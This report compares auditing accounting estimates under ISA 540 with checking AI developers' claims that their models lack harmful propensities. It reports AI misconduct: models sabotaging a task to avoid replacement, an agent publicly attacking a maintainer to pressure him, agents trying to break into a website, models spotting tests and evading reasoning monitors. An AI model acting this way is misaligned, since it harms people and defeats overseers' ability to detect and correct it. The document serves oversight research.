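# Auditing accounting estimates as a model for judging whether an AI model has harmful propensities

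## What auditors of estimates do, and what AI developers claim about their models

An accounting estimate is an amount of money in a company's financial statements that nobody can observe directly. The company's managers calculate it using a method, assumptions and the data they have. Common examples are the loans a bank expects to go unpaid, the cost of honouring warranties, the pensions a firm will owe its retired staff, and the outcome of a pending lawsuit. Auditors, the outside accountants who examine financial statements, cannot observe these amounts either, but every year they publish opinions on statements that contain many of them. The international standard for this work is ISA 540 (Revised), *Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*.

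Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish claims that are similarly hard to check. A company that releases a language model (a program that produces text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer) may state that the model does not tend to deceive its users or sabotage their work. No instrument measures such a tendency directly, so anyone checking the claim has to rely on indirect evidence. Auditors have a settled routine for using indirect evidence to check estimates of sums of money, and a similar routine might also work for claims about AI systems.

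### A figure that no document can prove

The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples*, which accompanies the accounting rules known as International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), includes an example about a lawsuit. Ten people die after a wedding, possibly from food poisoning caused by a company's products. Claimants sue the company for damages, and it disputes liability. At the end of the first year, its lawyers advise that it will probably win, so it records no provision (a liability of uncertain timing or amount). It only describes the case in the notes to its accounts, and may omit that description if the chance of paying anything is remote. A year later, after developments in the case, the lawyers advise that the company will probably lose, so it must record a provision for its best estimate of the cost of settling.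 According to *IAS 37*, a summary of the rules on IAS Plus, a reference site run by the accounting firm Deloitte, the test is whether an obligation is "more likely than not" to exist on all the available evidence.

No document can prove either entry correct. The court papers show what the claimants want, the lawyers' letter is a professional opinion about what a judge will do, and earlier verdicts concern other companies and other deaths. Only the judgment would settle the amount, and the company must publish its accounts before then. Both entries count as proper accounting, although they are opposite treatments of the same wedding, because each fits the evidence that existed when the company approved the accounts containing it.

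Some estimates take much longer to resolve. In another of the IFRS Foundation's examples, a nuclear company records a provision of 300 million for dismantling its plant, which it expects to do between 2060 and 2070. If the work slips to 2100–2110, the provision falls to 136 million, even though the cost of the dismantling itself has not changed. The provision falls because of discounting, which counts a distant payment as less than a near one. At the company's rate of 2 per cent a year, a delay of 40 years divides the present value by 1.02 to the power of 40, or about 2.2. One assumption about timing therefore changes the liability by more than half, and nobody will learn which date was right until decades after the auditors have signed their report.

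### Who prepares the statements and who audits them

*International Standard on Auditing 200*, the general standard on audits from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), divides the work between a company's management and its auditor. Management, the people with executive responsibility for running the company, prepares the financial statements, usually overseen by a board. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether management has followed an accepted set of accounting rules, called a financial reporting framework, such as IFRS. The audit does not relieve management of responsibility for the statements, and the opinion does not guarantee that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

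An audit also depends on management agreeing beforehand to hand over all the relevant information it knows of, supply more on request, and let the auditor speak to anyone in the company whose evidence the auditor needs. The food company's auditor can therefore ask to see the lawyers' advice and question the staff who dealt with the suspect products.

Auditors look for material errors, which are those that could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements. They have no duty to find errors that are immaterial to the statements as a whole. Whether an error is material depends on both its size and its nature. For example, if a company earns 200 million a year, a provision that is 50,000 too low will not change anyone's view of the company, but one that is 50 million too low probably will.

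Auditors aim for reasonable assurance that financial statements are free of material errors. ISA 200 defines reasonable assurance as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Auditors gather evidence until the risk of giving a wrong opinion on materially misstated statements is acceptably low, and they accept that most of this evidence will be, in the standard's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive".

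*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard for checking claims about matters other than past finances, includes a weaker level called limited assurance. The practitioner does less work than under reasonable assurance and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. Instead of giving a positive opinion on the information, the practitioner reports only whether anything turned up that suggests a material misstatement. A reader who overlooks this wording may think the check was more thorough than it was.

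### What ISA 540 requires

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, and national bodies adopt them. In the Philippines, for instance, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Council (AASC) reproduces the international text in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* and adds a short preface. Britain has its own edition, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *ISA (UK) 540* (2025).

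Paragraph 12 of ISA 540 defines six terms, and the food-poisoning case can illustrate all of them. Suppose that in the second year the lawyers expect a settlement to cost between 4 million and 9 million, and management records 5 million.

- The provision is an accounting estimate, a monetary amount whose measurement is subject to estimation uncertainty.
- Estimation uncertainty is "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". More careful work might narrow the span between 4 million and 9 million, but it could not close it.
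- The 5 million is management's point estimate, the amount that management selected for the accounts.
- An auditor who works out a separate figure to compare with the 5 million has an auditor's point estimate. If the result is a span of figures, it is an auditor's range.
- The outcome is whatever the company finally pays.
- Management bias is a lack of neutrality in preparing information. Managers who settle on 5 million because a higher figure would sink the year's profit target are biased in this sense, and the guidance attached to the standard makes clear that bias can also be unintentional.

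An estimate's outcome does not always help the auditor judge the estimate. A valuation may reflect what buyers and sellers thought an asset was worth on 31 December. If the company sells the asset in June for a different price, buyers may have changed their minds since then, in which case the auditor learns little from the sale about whether the December figure was sound.

Under paragraph 11, the auditor's objective is to obtain enough good evidence about whether estimates and the accompanying disclosures are "reasonable in the context of the applicable financial reporting framework". By paragraph 9's definition, an estimate is reasonable if management has properly applied the accounting rules for choosing a method, assumptions and data, selecting the point estimate, and describing how it arrived at the figure and how uncertain the figure is. Whether the figure turns out to be correct is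 a separate matter, so the 5 million could be reasonable even if the court later awards 12 million. If management had picked 5 million at random, the estimate would not be reasonable even if the court awarded exactly that sum.

The current standard, ISA 540 (Revised), dates from 2018. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2018), written by the board's staff, describes two main pressures behind the revision. The first was IFRS 9, an accounting standard in force from January 2018 that requires banks to record the losses they expect on their loans. A central figure in a bank's accounts therefore now depends on forecasts and often on complex models. The second was that audit regulators' inspectors kept reporting the same weaknesses in auditors' work on estimates. The board revised the whole standard, rather than issuing guidance for bank audits alone, because it concluded that most, if not all, of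 the problems with loan losses also arise with other complex estimates. It received 69 comment letters on its draft, and 17 of the 18 members present voted for the final version in June 2018. The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The board is now asking auditors and others how well it has worked, through IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026).

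Paragraph 18 contains the core of the method. When auditors test an estimate, they must use one or more of three approaches:

1. Look at later events, up to the date of the auditor's report. If the food company settles the case in February and the auditor signs in March, the settlement is strong evidence about the December provision, as long as circumstances did not change in between.
2. Test how management made the estimate. The auditor examines the method, the significant assumptions and the data, and then how management chose its point estimate and described the uncertainty.
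3. Make an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range, and compare management's figure with it. In the lawsuit, the auditor might ask a different lawyer for a view.

Auditors must obtain more persuasive evidence when the risk of a material error is greater. The same paragraph forbids them to design their work so that it favours evidence supporting management's figure or leaves out evidence against it.

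The United States has a separate standard for audits of public companies, *AS 2501*, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit those companies. PCAOB adopted it in December 2018, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it in July 2019, according to the project history of PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements*. PCAOB's reason was much like the IAASB's. It wrote in the Federal Register that its inspections had revealed "a recurring pattern of deficiencies" in this area. Under AS 2501, too, auditors use one approach or a combination. In PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, the board's staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's number and give too much weight to whatever confirms it.

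Unlike ISA 540's, AS 2501's definition of an estimate expressly covers a decision *not* to recognise something in the accounts. By that definition, the food company also made an estimate in the first year, when it considered a possible liability and recorded nothing.

### What developers claim about their models

An AI model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Capability does not determine propensity. A model may be able to write a program that wipes a company's records but never do so unless a user asks. A much less capable model may habitually tell users that it has finished work it never did.

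Claims about capabilities and claims about propensities also call for different evidence. To test for a dangerous capability, developers can ask the model directly to do the dangerous thing and give it every help, and one clear success shows that the capability exists. A propensity concerns how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions, so finding no instances in testing doesn't fully settle the question. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials in which a model could gain something by lying to its user, and it never lies. If the true rate of lying were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no lies would still be about 5 per cent (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). A model that passed this test could therefore tell some 300 lies a day if it met such situations 100,000 times a day.

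This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it does in ordinary use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the press release for this year's edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". For example, Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* recounts that the AI company Anthropic disclosed, in its own published analysis, that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become suspicious that it was being tested. Such suspicion makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about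 behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that a model is hiding anything.

An AI model's behavior can change in response to being measured, and accounting has no close equivalent. Managers may well conceal things from an auditor, and ISA 540 deals with that possibility under bias and fraud. But the amount a court will award in a lawsuit does not depend on whether an auditor is examining the company's provision for it.

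An alignment assessment is an examination of a model for harmful propensities, carried out by its developer or an outsider. Assessors typically put the model in staged situations where it could deceive or evade supervision, and read records of what it did. They may also study the model's internal computations for signs that don't appear in its answers. Developers publish the results mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and their results. In a risk report, the developer also uses the test results and the safeguards in place to argue how much danger its models pose.

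Developers often conclude that they looked for a certain harmful propensity and found no significant sign of it. Much like the food company in the first year, they have considered a possible problem and, in effect, entered a zero. An auditor would test the company's zero, and there is a good case for testing the developers' claim in the same way.

### Matching the roles

In this analogy, the AI developer is like a company's management, the assessor (whoever independently examines the developer's claim) is like the auditor, and the published report is like the financial statements. Some of these matches are closer than others.

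| In a financial audit | For an AI model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The developer | Close. Both report on their own work and gain from a favourable result. |
| The auditor | The assessor | Partial. Auditors can insist on access to records and staff, while an assessor often depends on what the developer agrees to share. |
| Financial statements | The system card or risk report | Partial. Accounting rules fix much of what the statements contain, while developers largely decide what their reports cover. |
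| An accounting estimate | The claim that a model lacks a harmful propensity | Partial. An estimate is a sum of money, while the claim usually comes in words. |
| The financial reporting framework | No settled counterpart | Weak. Without agreed criteria, "reasonable" has no fixed meaning. |
| Investors and lenders | Customers, regulators and the public | Partial. A harmful model can injure people who never dealt with the developer. |

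The missing framework is probably the most serious of these gaps, because ISA 540 defines "reasonable" entirely by reference to one. But the assurance profession has general terms that fit claims outside finance. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party responsible for the subject matter, the party that measures it against criteria, the practitioner, and the intended users. An AI developer usually fills the first two roles, because it both builds the model and measures its behaviour.

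ISAE 3000 also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurement, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. An outside group that reviews a developer's system card is doing something like attestation, while one that runs its own tests and publishes the findings is closer to a direct engagement. The audit of an estimate starts from a figure that management has already chosen, so ISA 540 should be most useful where a developer has already made a definite claim.

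*Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), called the assurance system for financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance". It described a system in which a standard-setter writes the rules and an independent, certified professional evaluates the company against them. Ideas it drew from public comments included an oversight board for AI, similar to the PCAOB, that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another idea was to require public companies to assess their own controls over AI risk each year and have auditors attest to the assessment. The accounting firm PwC, which earns part of its income from audits, recommended financial reporting to policymakers as "the gold standard". NTIA was more measured, judging the US arrangement for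 setting accounting and auditing standards "relatively effective" while acknowledging criticism of it.

NTIA's discussion is about institutions: who writes the standards, who inspects the auditors, and what companies must disclose. It does not cover how an auditor tests a figure that nobody can observe, and no published work appears to have applied ISA 540 to claims about the propensities of AI models. The detailed comparison between those claims and accounting estimates, here and in later sections, is therefore original reasoning by analogy. The cited sources support the facts about auditing and AI models, but the comparison itself depends on the arguments given in this report.

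## Stating the claim and deciding how much evidence it needs

Before auditors test an estimate, they establish what it should measure and how likely it is to be wrong. Accounting rules define what to measure, and paragraphs 13 to 20 of ISA 540 cover the risk of error. Someone assessing an AI model has no equivalent of the accounting rules, so they have to start by working out what the developer's claim means.

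### "Reasonable" under which rules?

Under paragraph 9 of ISA 540, an estimate can be reasonable only in relation to an accounting framework. Guidance in IAASA's *Proposed ISA (Ireland) 540 (Revised August 2018)* (2018), the Irish audit regulator's draft of its national edition, makes this stricter by requiring management both to comply with the framework's requirements and to make judgements that suit the purpose of the measurement. That purpose varies across the four international accounting standards that cover many of the hardest estimates, since management measures something different under each one.

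- IFRS 13 defines fair value as the price a company would receive for an asset, or pay someone to take over a liability, in an orderly transaction on the measurement date. The company's own plans for the asset do not matter unless other buyers would share them.
- Under IAS 36, a company checks whether an asset is worth less than its value in the books. It compares the book value with the proceeds of selling the asset, after costs, or with the present value of the cash it expects from using the asset, whichever is higher.
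- Under IAS 37, a provision is the best estimate of what it would cost to settle an existing obligation. For a single lawsuit this may be the most likely outcome, while for thousands of warranty claims it is an average weighted by probability.
- The expected loan losses that banks record under IFRS 9 are also probability-weighted averages. A bank must allow for the possibility of a loss even when that possibility is very small.

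The same odds can therefore produce very different entries. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it 10 million. Under IAS 37, it records no loss because it will probably win, but it describes the case in the notes. If a bank has a 10 per cent chance of losing all of a 10 million loan within the year, it records a loss of about 1 million under IFRS 9.

When a developer states that it found no significant sign of a harmful propensity, readers cannot tell which of two claims it is making. It might mean that the propensity is probably absent, as in the lawsuit, or that the expected harm is negligible even after allowing for the chance that the propensity is there, which is closer to what a bank would have to show. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be compatible with the first claim but not the second.

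### Whether the claim has suitable criteria

Outside financial audits, the assurance profession deals with this problem before the work starts. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners must turn down an engagement that lacks certain preconditions, unless the law requires them to accept it. One precondition is that suitable criteria exist for measuring the subject. The criteria must be relevant to the decisions of the people who will use the information, and complete enough to cover anything that could affect those decisions. They must also be neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach similar results in similar circumstances.

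The claim "This model lacks harmful propensities" is relevant, since customers and regulators want to know whether it is true, but it is far from complete, because it doesn't specify which propensities count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's latest model achieved the best scores to date on its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios, and is much less likely than recent models to overstep its boundaries. But the model's *System Card* (2026) also covers tests of it as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests on security tasks at the lowest rate of the models compared. Whether it has a harmful propensity depends partly on whether helping a malicious user counts as one.

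Reliability is also a problem, because small changes in a test can greatly change the result. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a scenario in which Google's Gemini models summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing them. The models sabotaged the work in 6.2 per cent of cases. Removing one sentence about "wiping model weights" reduced the rate to 0.2 per cent. Two competent assessors who chose different versions of this scenario would report rates that differ by a factor of 31.

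Developers choose their own comparisons, which can undermine neutrality. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a long review of the safety documents for Google's newest model, the blogger thezvi accuses Google of selectively comparing the model with two predecessors so that it always comes out ahead. He also complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant, which is a failure of understandability.

Verbal ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". (Misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developer intended.) Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It was right to revise the rating, but the summary attaches no number to either phrase, so readers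 know the risk went up but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Assurance is still possible despite these failures, because ISAE 3000 allows the parties to develop criteria for a particular engagement, as long as the people who rely on the conclusion can see them. An assessor and a developer could do the same by agreeing on a list of behaviours, conditions and thresholds and publishing it with the result.

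### What existing frameworks supply

The closest thing to an official list of harmful propensities is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security treats model propensities, like capabilities, as a source of systemic risk. Its examples include misalignment with human intentions, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. An assessor could use the list to check for omissions.

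Under the Code, signatories set their own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, but can choose whether to consider propensities too. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board, but places no direct obligations on an outside assurance provider. They found little evidence that assurance yet covers developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

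Those company frameworks do not fill the gap either. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, set "critical capability levels" for most risks. These are thresholds that help determine how much risk the company will accept. The levels for misalignment were exploratory and had no explicit acceptance criteria. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the update, the company has since added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment earlier, but these are also thresholds for capabilities rather than propensities.

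AI therefore has no equivalent of the IFRS used in an audit, so the assessor would have to write most of the criteria, starting with a claim precise enough to test.

### Rewriting two published claims

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment that partly covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). According to thezvi's summary, overreach has gone down. In the passages he quotes, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching a threshold for stealth and situational awareness that would indicate a potential to evade human oversight. Google also says it has put mitigations in place. Together, these amount to a claim that the model misbehaves less than its predecessors, may be getting better at hiding misbehaviour, and is safe to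 use with the safeguards.

Anthropic claims that for Opus 5.5 the "risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". It supports this mainly with a behavioural audit and its August *Risk Report* (2026). The audit consists of roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. In the report, Anthropic argues separately that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Stating a probability is an improvement on Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), where one heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", left no room for uncertainty.

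Each claim could be restated in any of three forms that are easier to test. The thresholds in the table are invented for illustration, and neither developer has made these exact claims.

| Form of the claim | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of a named behaviour in named conditions | When a task is impossible with the tools allowed, the model exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. | In coding tasks lasting several hours, the model takes a hard-to-reverse action without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. | Behaviours nobody named and conditions nobody staged |
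| Probability of a hidden, lasting goal | The probability that the model pursues a concealed goal across many kinds of task is below 1 per cent. | The same, with the evidence for Opus 5.5 given separately from that for earlier models. | Harm from carelessness, or from bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts |
| Expected harm | With the stated safeguards, expected losses from unauthorised actions are below a stated sum per year. | The same, counting use inside Anthropic as well as by customers. | Whether the model or the safeguards keep the losses low |

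A rate is the easiest of these to test, because an assessor can repeat the conditions and count. But good results for one behaviour may not carry over to another, so an assessor should not assume that a model that rarely cheats also rarely misbehaves in other ways. *Why do models task game* does report, however, that across many models, those that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions. The paper treats this as weak evidence of a general propensity, because something else, such as the developer's priorities, could explain both.

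A hidden goal is the propensity many people worry about most, and the hardest to express as a rate. A model with such a goal might behave perfectly for months and act on the goal only when it had a good opportunity. The probability that a model has a hidden goal describes the assessor's uncertainty about that single model, so repeating a test doesn't measure it directly.

Expected harm resembles the bank's measure under IFRS 9. It is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but developers can reduce it by containing a model with harmful propensities very securely, which makes the claim as much about the containment as about the model. An average also hides how bad the worst case is. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10 million, but few people would find the two equally acceptable.

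All three forms must account for the fact that a disposition can exist without ever showing. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model might be disposed to sabotage any attempt to replace it but never encounter one. Its observed rate of sabotage and the resulting harm would both be zero until somebody gave it a document that revealed such an attempt.

A company that guarantees another firm's loan takes on an obligation when it signs, even if the lender never demands payment. Similarly, a model can have a harmful propensity even if it never causes harm. An auditor can establish the obligation by reading the contract, but assessors must infer a model's propensities from its behaviour in staged conditions and from partial evidence about its internal computations. A developer making a claim about propensities should therefore state the rates of harmful behaviour and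 the probability of a hidden goal separately, and not substitute low expected harm for either.

### Searching for what is missing

Every set of accounts contains implicit claims, which auditors call assertions. For assets, auditors often worry most about existence, such as whether the stock a company lists is actually there. For liabilities, they usually worry most about completeness, or whether the accounts leave anything out. A developer's claim that its model has no harmful propensities is closest to an assertion of completeness.

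The two assertions require auditors to work in opposite directions. To test existence, they start with an entry in the books and check that the item it records exists. That approach cannot reveal a missing liability, because there is no entry to start from, so they look for missing liabilities by starting outside the books. They examine payments made after the year-end to see whether any settled a debt from before it. They match records of delivered goods against recorded bills, read the minutes of board meetings, and look through legal fees for signs of disputes that nobody has mentioned. They may also write directly to the company's lawyers. When they ask suppliers to confirm what the company owes, they include regular suppliers with small or zero balances, because the company may owe them more than its books show.

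ISA 540 applies the same idea to estimates. Under paragraph 13, auditors learn about the company's transactions, events and regulation, and use this to work out which estimates to expect in its accounts. If the food company's auditor heard about ten deaths after a wedding, they would expect to find something about them in the accounts, and would ask why if there were nothing.

By this reasoning, an assessor who receives only the developer's own tests is like an auditor who sees only a company's books. The assessor can rerun the tests, check the scoring and find out whether the developer exaggerated its results, but these checks would not uncover a propensity that the developer never tested for. To look for one, the assessor needs other sources: user complaints, records of real use, interviews with staff, and a list of tests that the developer ran but did not publish.

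Other developers' models are another useful source, because any behaviour found in one company's model is reasonable to look for in another's. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) describes simulations in which researchers looked for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself. The post also describes a case from outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution. The agent then published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. More recently, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), agents tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during tests by Trajectory Labs, which said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI had not verified this.

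The comparison with unrecorded liabilities understates the assessor's difficulty in one respect. Almost every debt has a creditor who knows about it, so a company that hides a debt leaves evidence in somebody else's records. A propensity that nobody has yet triggered leaves no such evidence, so searching outside the developer's tests can find only behaviour that has already occurred. An assessor who did no outside search should limit the conclusion to the behaviours that the developer tested.

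### When no reliable estimate exists

Under IAS 37, a company that has an obligation but cannot reliably estimate its amount records no figure for it. The company instead describes the obligation in the notes and, where practicable, explains the uncertainties about its amount and timing. The standard calls such cases "extremely rare" because a company can nearly always work out a range of possible outcomes, which is usually enough to support an estimate. Without that restriction, a company could avoid recording an embarrassing liability by calling it unmeasurable.

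Claims about rates should seldom qualify for this exception. If a developer can name a behaviour and stage the conditions, it can count how often the behaviour occurs and give a range. The range may apply only to those conditions, so the developer should state them alongside the range.

The case against giving a single number is much stronger for the probability that a model has a hidden, lasting goal. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of similar houses have burned down. There is no comparable record of ordinary commercial models that turned out to have hidden goals, and a clean record is hard to interpret if such goals are hard to detect. One assessor might defend 0.1 per cent and another 10 per cent from the same evidence. A sensible test is whether every figure in the defensible range would lead to the same decision. If 0.1 per cent would justify releasing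 the model and 10 per cent would not, a single number from the middle would mislead, and the developer should describe the uncertainty instead.

A developer that calls a hidden goal "very unlikely" is making an estimate, even if it gives no number. It should be able to state the range it has in mind and defend it. If it can't, it should withdraw the words and disclose that it doesn't know how likely a hidden goal is. Estimates of expected harm have the same problem when a large part of the total comes from a hidden goal.

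### Inherent risk and control risk

Once the claim is clear, the auditor decides how much evidence it needs. IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised) — Requirements*, a flowchart of the standard, shows the order of the steps. Auditors learn about the company and its controls, review how earlier estimates turned out, and decide whether they need specialists. Then, under paragraph 16, they assess inherent risk and control risk separately.

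Inherent risk is the risk that a claim is materially wrong, before considering the company's controls. It rises with estimation uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity. IAASA's edition also mentions changes in circumstances and susceptibility to bias or fraud. Auditors place each estimate on a spectrum from low to high risk, based on how likely an error is and how large it might be.

Most claims about propensities would score badly on every factor. Rare behaviour is hard to measure, training is complex, and deciding whether a model deceived someone or made a mistake often takes judgement. Models also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, while most companies produce annual accounts. The developer has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. The evidence needed also depends on the stakes, so a claim about a model's tendency to overstep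 permissions needs far more evidence if the model runs a hospital's computers than if it recommends films.

Concealment does not fit neatly into this list, because a sufficiently capable model might disguise its own tendencies, which a warranty provision cannot do. Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 is approaching the company's stealth threshold, and the first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". According to thezvi, Gemini 4 can often evade monitors that read its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Inherent risk therefore grows with capability even if the model's tendencies stay the same, so a clean result from a weak model is more reassuring than the same result from a strong one.

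Control risk is the risk that the company's own procedures fail to prevent a material error or to catch and correct it. For an AI developer, these controls include checks on training that stop bad tendencies from developing, and internal tests that find them before the company publishes its claim. For example, in passages that thezvi quotes, Google writes that it avoids training Gemini directly against its monitors because doing so could teach a model to hide its reasoning. An assessor with access to training records could check whether Google followed this policy.

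Controls that only contain damage, such as restricting a model's internet access, reduce expected harm. They do not make a claim about the model's propensities more likely to be true, just as a sprinkler system limits a company's fire losses without improving its bookkeeping.

Under paragraph 6 of ISA 540, auditors cannot lower their assessment of risk because of a control unless they have tested whether it works. Under paragraph 19, they must test controls if other evidence would not be enough. Behavioural tests alone will often not be enough to support a claim about hidden goals, so by analogy the assessor would also need to examine the controls over training. The assessor could not lower their assessment of risk just because a system card describes those controls.

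Auditors must also decide, under paragraph 17, which risks are "significant" and so need special attention. They must understand the controls that address these risks. If they plan to rely on those controls, paragraph 20 requires them to test the controls in the current period, even if they tested them last year. If they rely only on direct tests of the figures, they must examine individual items as well as overall patterns. A hidden goal in a widely used model would surely be a significant risk. The equivalent requirements would be to test the training controls again for each new model, and to read individual records of its behaviour as well as average scores.

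### The audit risk model

Auditors often combine these assessments in a formula. Audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error, is the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss the error. Auditors assess inherent and control risk, choose an acceptable level of audit risk, and use the formula to work out how thorough their tests must be.

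Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, so inherent risk is 100 per cent. Tests of the company's controls suggest that they would miss half of all material errors, so control risk is 50 per cent. The auditor's own tests may then miss no more than one error in ten:

5% = 100% × 50% × 10%

If the auditor had not tested the controls, control risk would be 100 per cent, and detection risk would have to fall to 5 per cent.

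For an AI model, these percentages translate into numbers of trials. In the earlier example of a model that lies 0.3 per cent of the time, 1,000 trials left a 5 per cent chance of seeing no lies. If good controls justify accepting a 10 per cent chance instead, about 770 trials are enough. That reduces the number of trials by about 230, which makes little difference when a computer can run them overnight. Sample size is therefore rarely the main obstacle. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating the same test will not reveal how it behaves otherwise.

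The multiplication is harder to defend. It gives the right answer if each percentage takes the earlier ones into account, so that detection risk is the share of errors getting past the controls that the auditor also misses. Estimating each factor separately and multiplying the results assumes that the developer's controls and the assessor's tests fail independently. Concealment makes that assumption doubtful, because a hidden fault that gets past the controls is more likely to get past the tests too.

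An invented example shows roughly how large the mistake is. In it, 100 models all have a harmful propensity, which 20 conceal and 80 do not. Within each group, the controls and the tests fail independently of each other.

| | Open faults | Concealed faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Get past the developer's controls | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Get past the assessor's tests | 2 | 8 | 10 |
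| Get past both | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8 |

Overall, the controls miss 50 per cent of the faults and the tests miss 10 per cent, as in the auditor's calculation. But the risk that both miss a fault is 8 per cent, not 5. In the worst case, the controls would also miss every fault that the tests miss, and the risk would be 10 per cent.

The evidence in real assessments may not be independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the alignment assessment for an earlier Anthropic model, points out that the AI systems doing the evaluating came largely from the same model family as the one under evaluation, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's August report concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four arguments, which draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current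 models, and the alignment assessment. The headings for these arguments describe such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If earlier models had successfully concealed the same fault, concealment could explain both their clean track record and the clean result of the new assessment.

An assessor should multiply the two percentages only if they can show that the developer's controls and the outside tests fail for different reasons. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to leave the controls out of the calculation and require the tests to reach the 5 per cent target by themselves.

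## Testing the developer's method, assumptions and data

Once auditors have decided how much evidence an estimate needs, they often start by testing how management made it. Paragraphs 22 to 27 of ISA 540 set out the steps. According to the guidance in the AASC edition, this approach can suit estimates that cover many small, similar items or that follow a calculation set by accounting rules. A bank's expected loan losses often fit both descriptions.

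ISA 540 distinguishes quite strictly between an estimate's method, assumptions and data. A method is a measurement technique, such as a formula for pricing share options. An assumption is a judgement, such as the choice of an interest rate. Data is information that people can observe directly or obtain from outside the company. A figure derived by interpreting data also counts as data if the technique has a well-established theoretical basis. Otherwise, auditors test it as an assumption.

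### A bank's loan losses

Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 million to small businesses. It expects 2 per cent of that money to be in default within a year, and it expects to lose 40 per cent of whatever defaults, after selling the property that borrowers pledged as security. Its provision is therefore:

1,000m × 2% × 40% = 8m

The auditor has set materiality at 2 million.

To test the method under paragraph 23, the auditor asks whether this formula meets the requirements of IFRS 9. For example, if a loan has become much riskier since the bank made it, IFRS 9 requires the bank to count the losses it expects over the loan's whole life, so a one-year default probability would be wrong for that loan. The auditor also asks whether the bank has changed the formula since last year, and why, and checks the arithmetic. If the bank uses a complex computer model, the auditor may ask whether its staff validated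 the model before relying on it, including by comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

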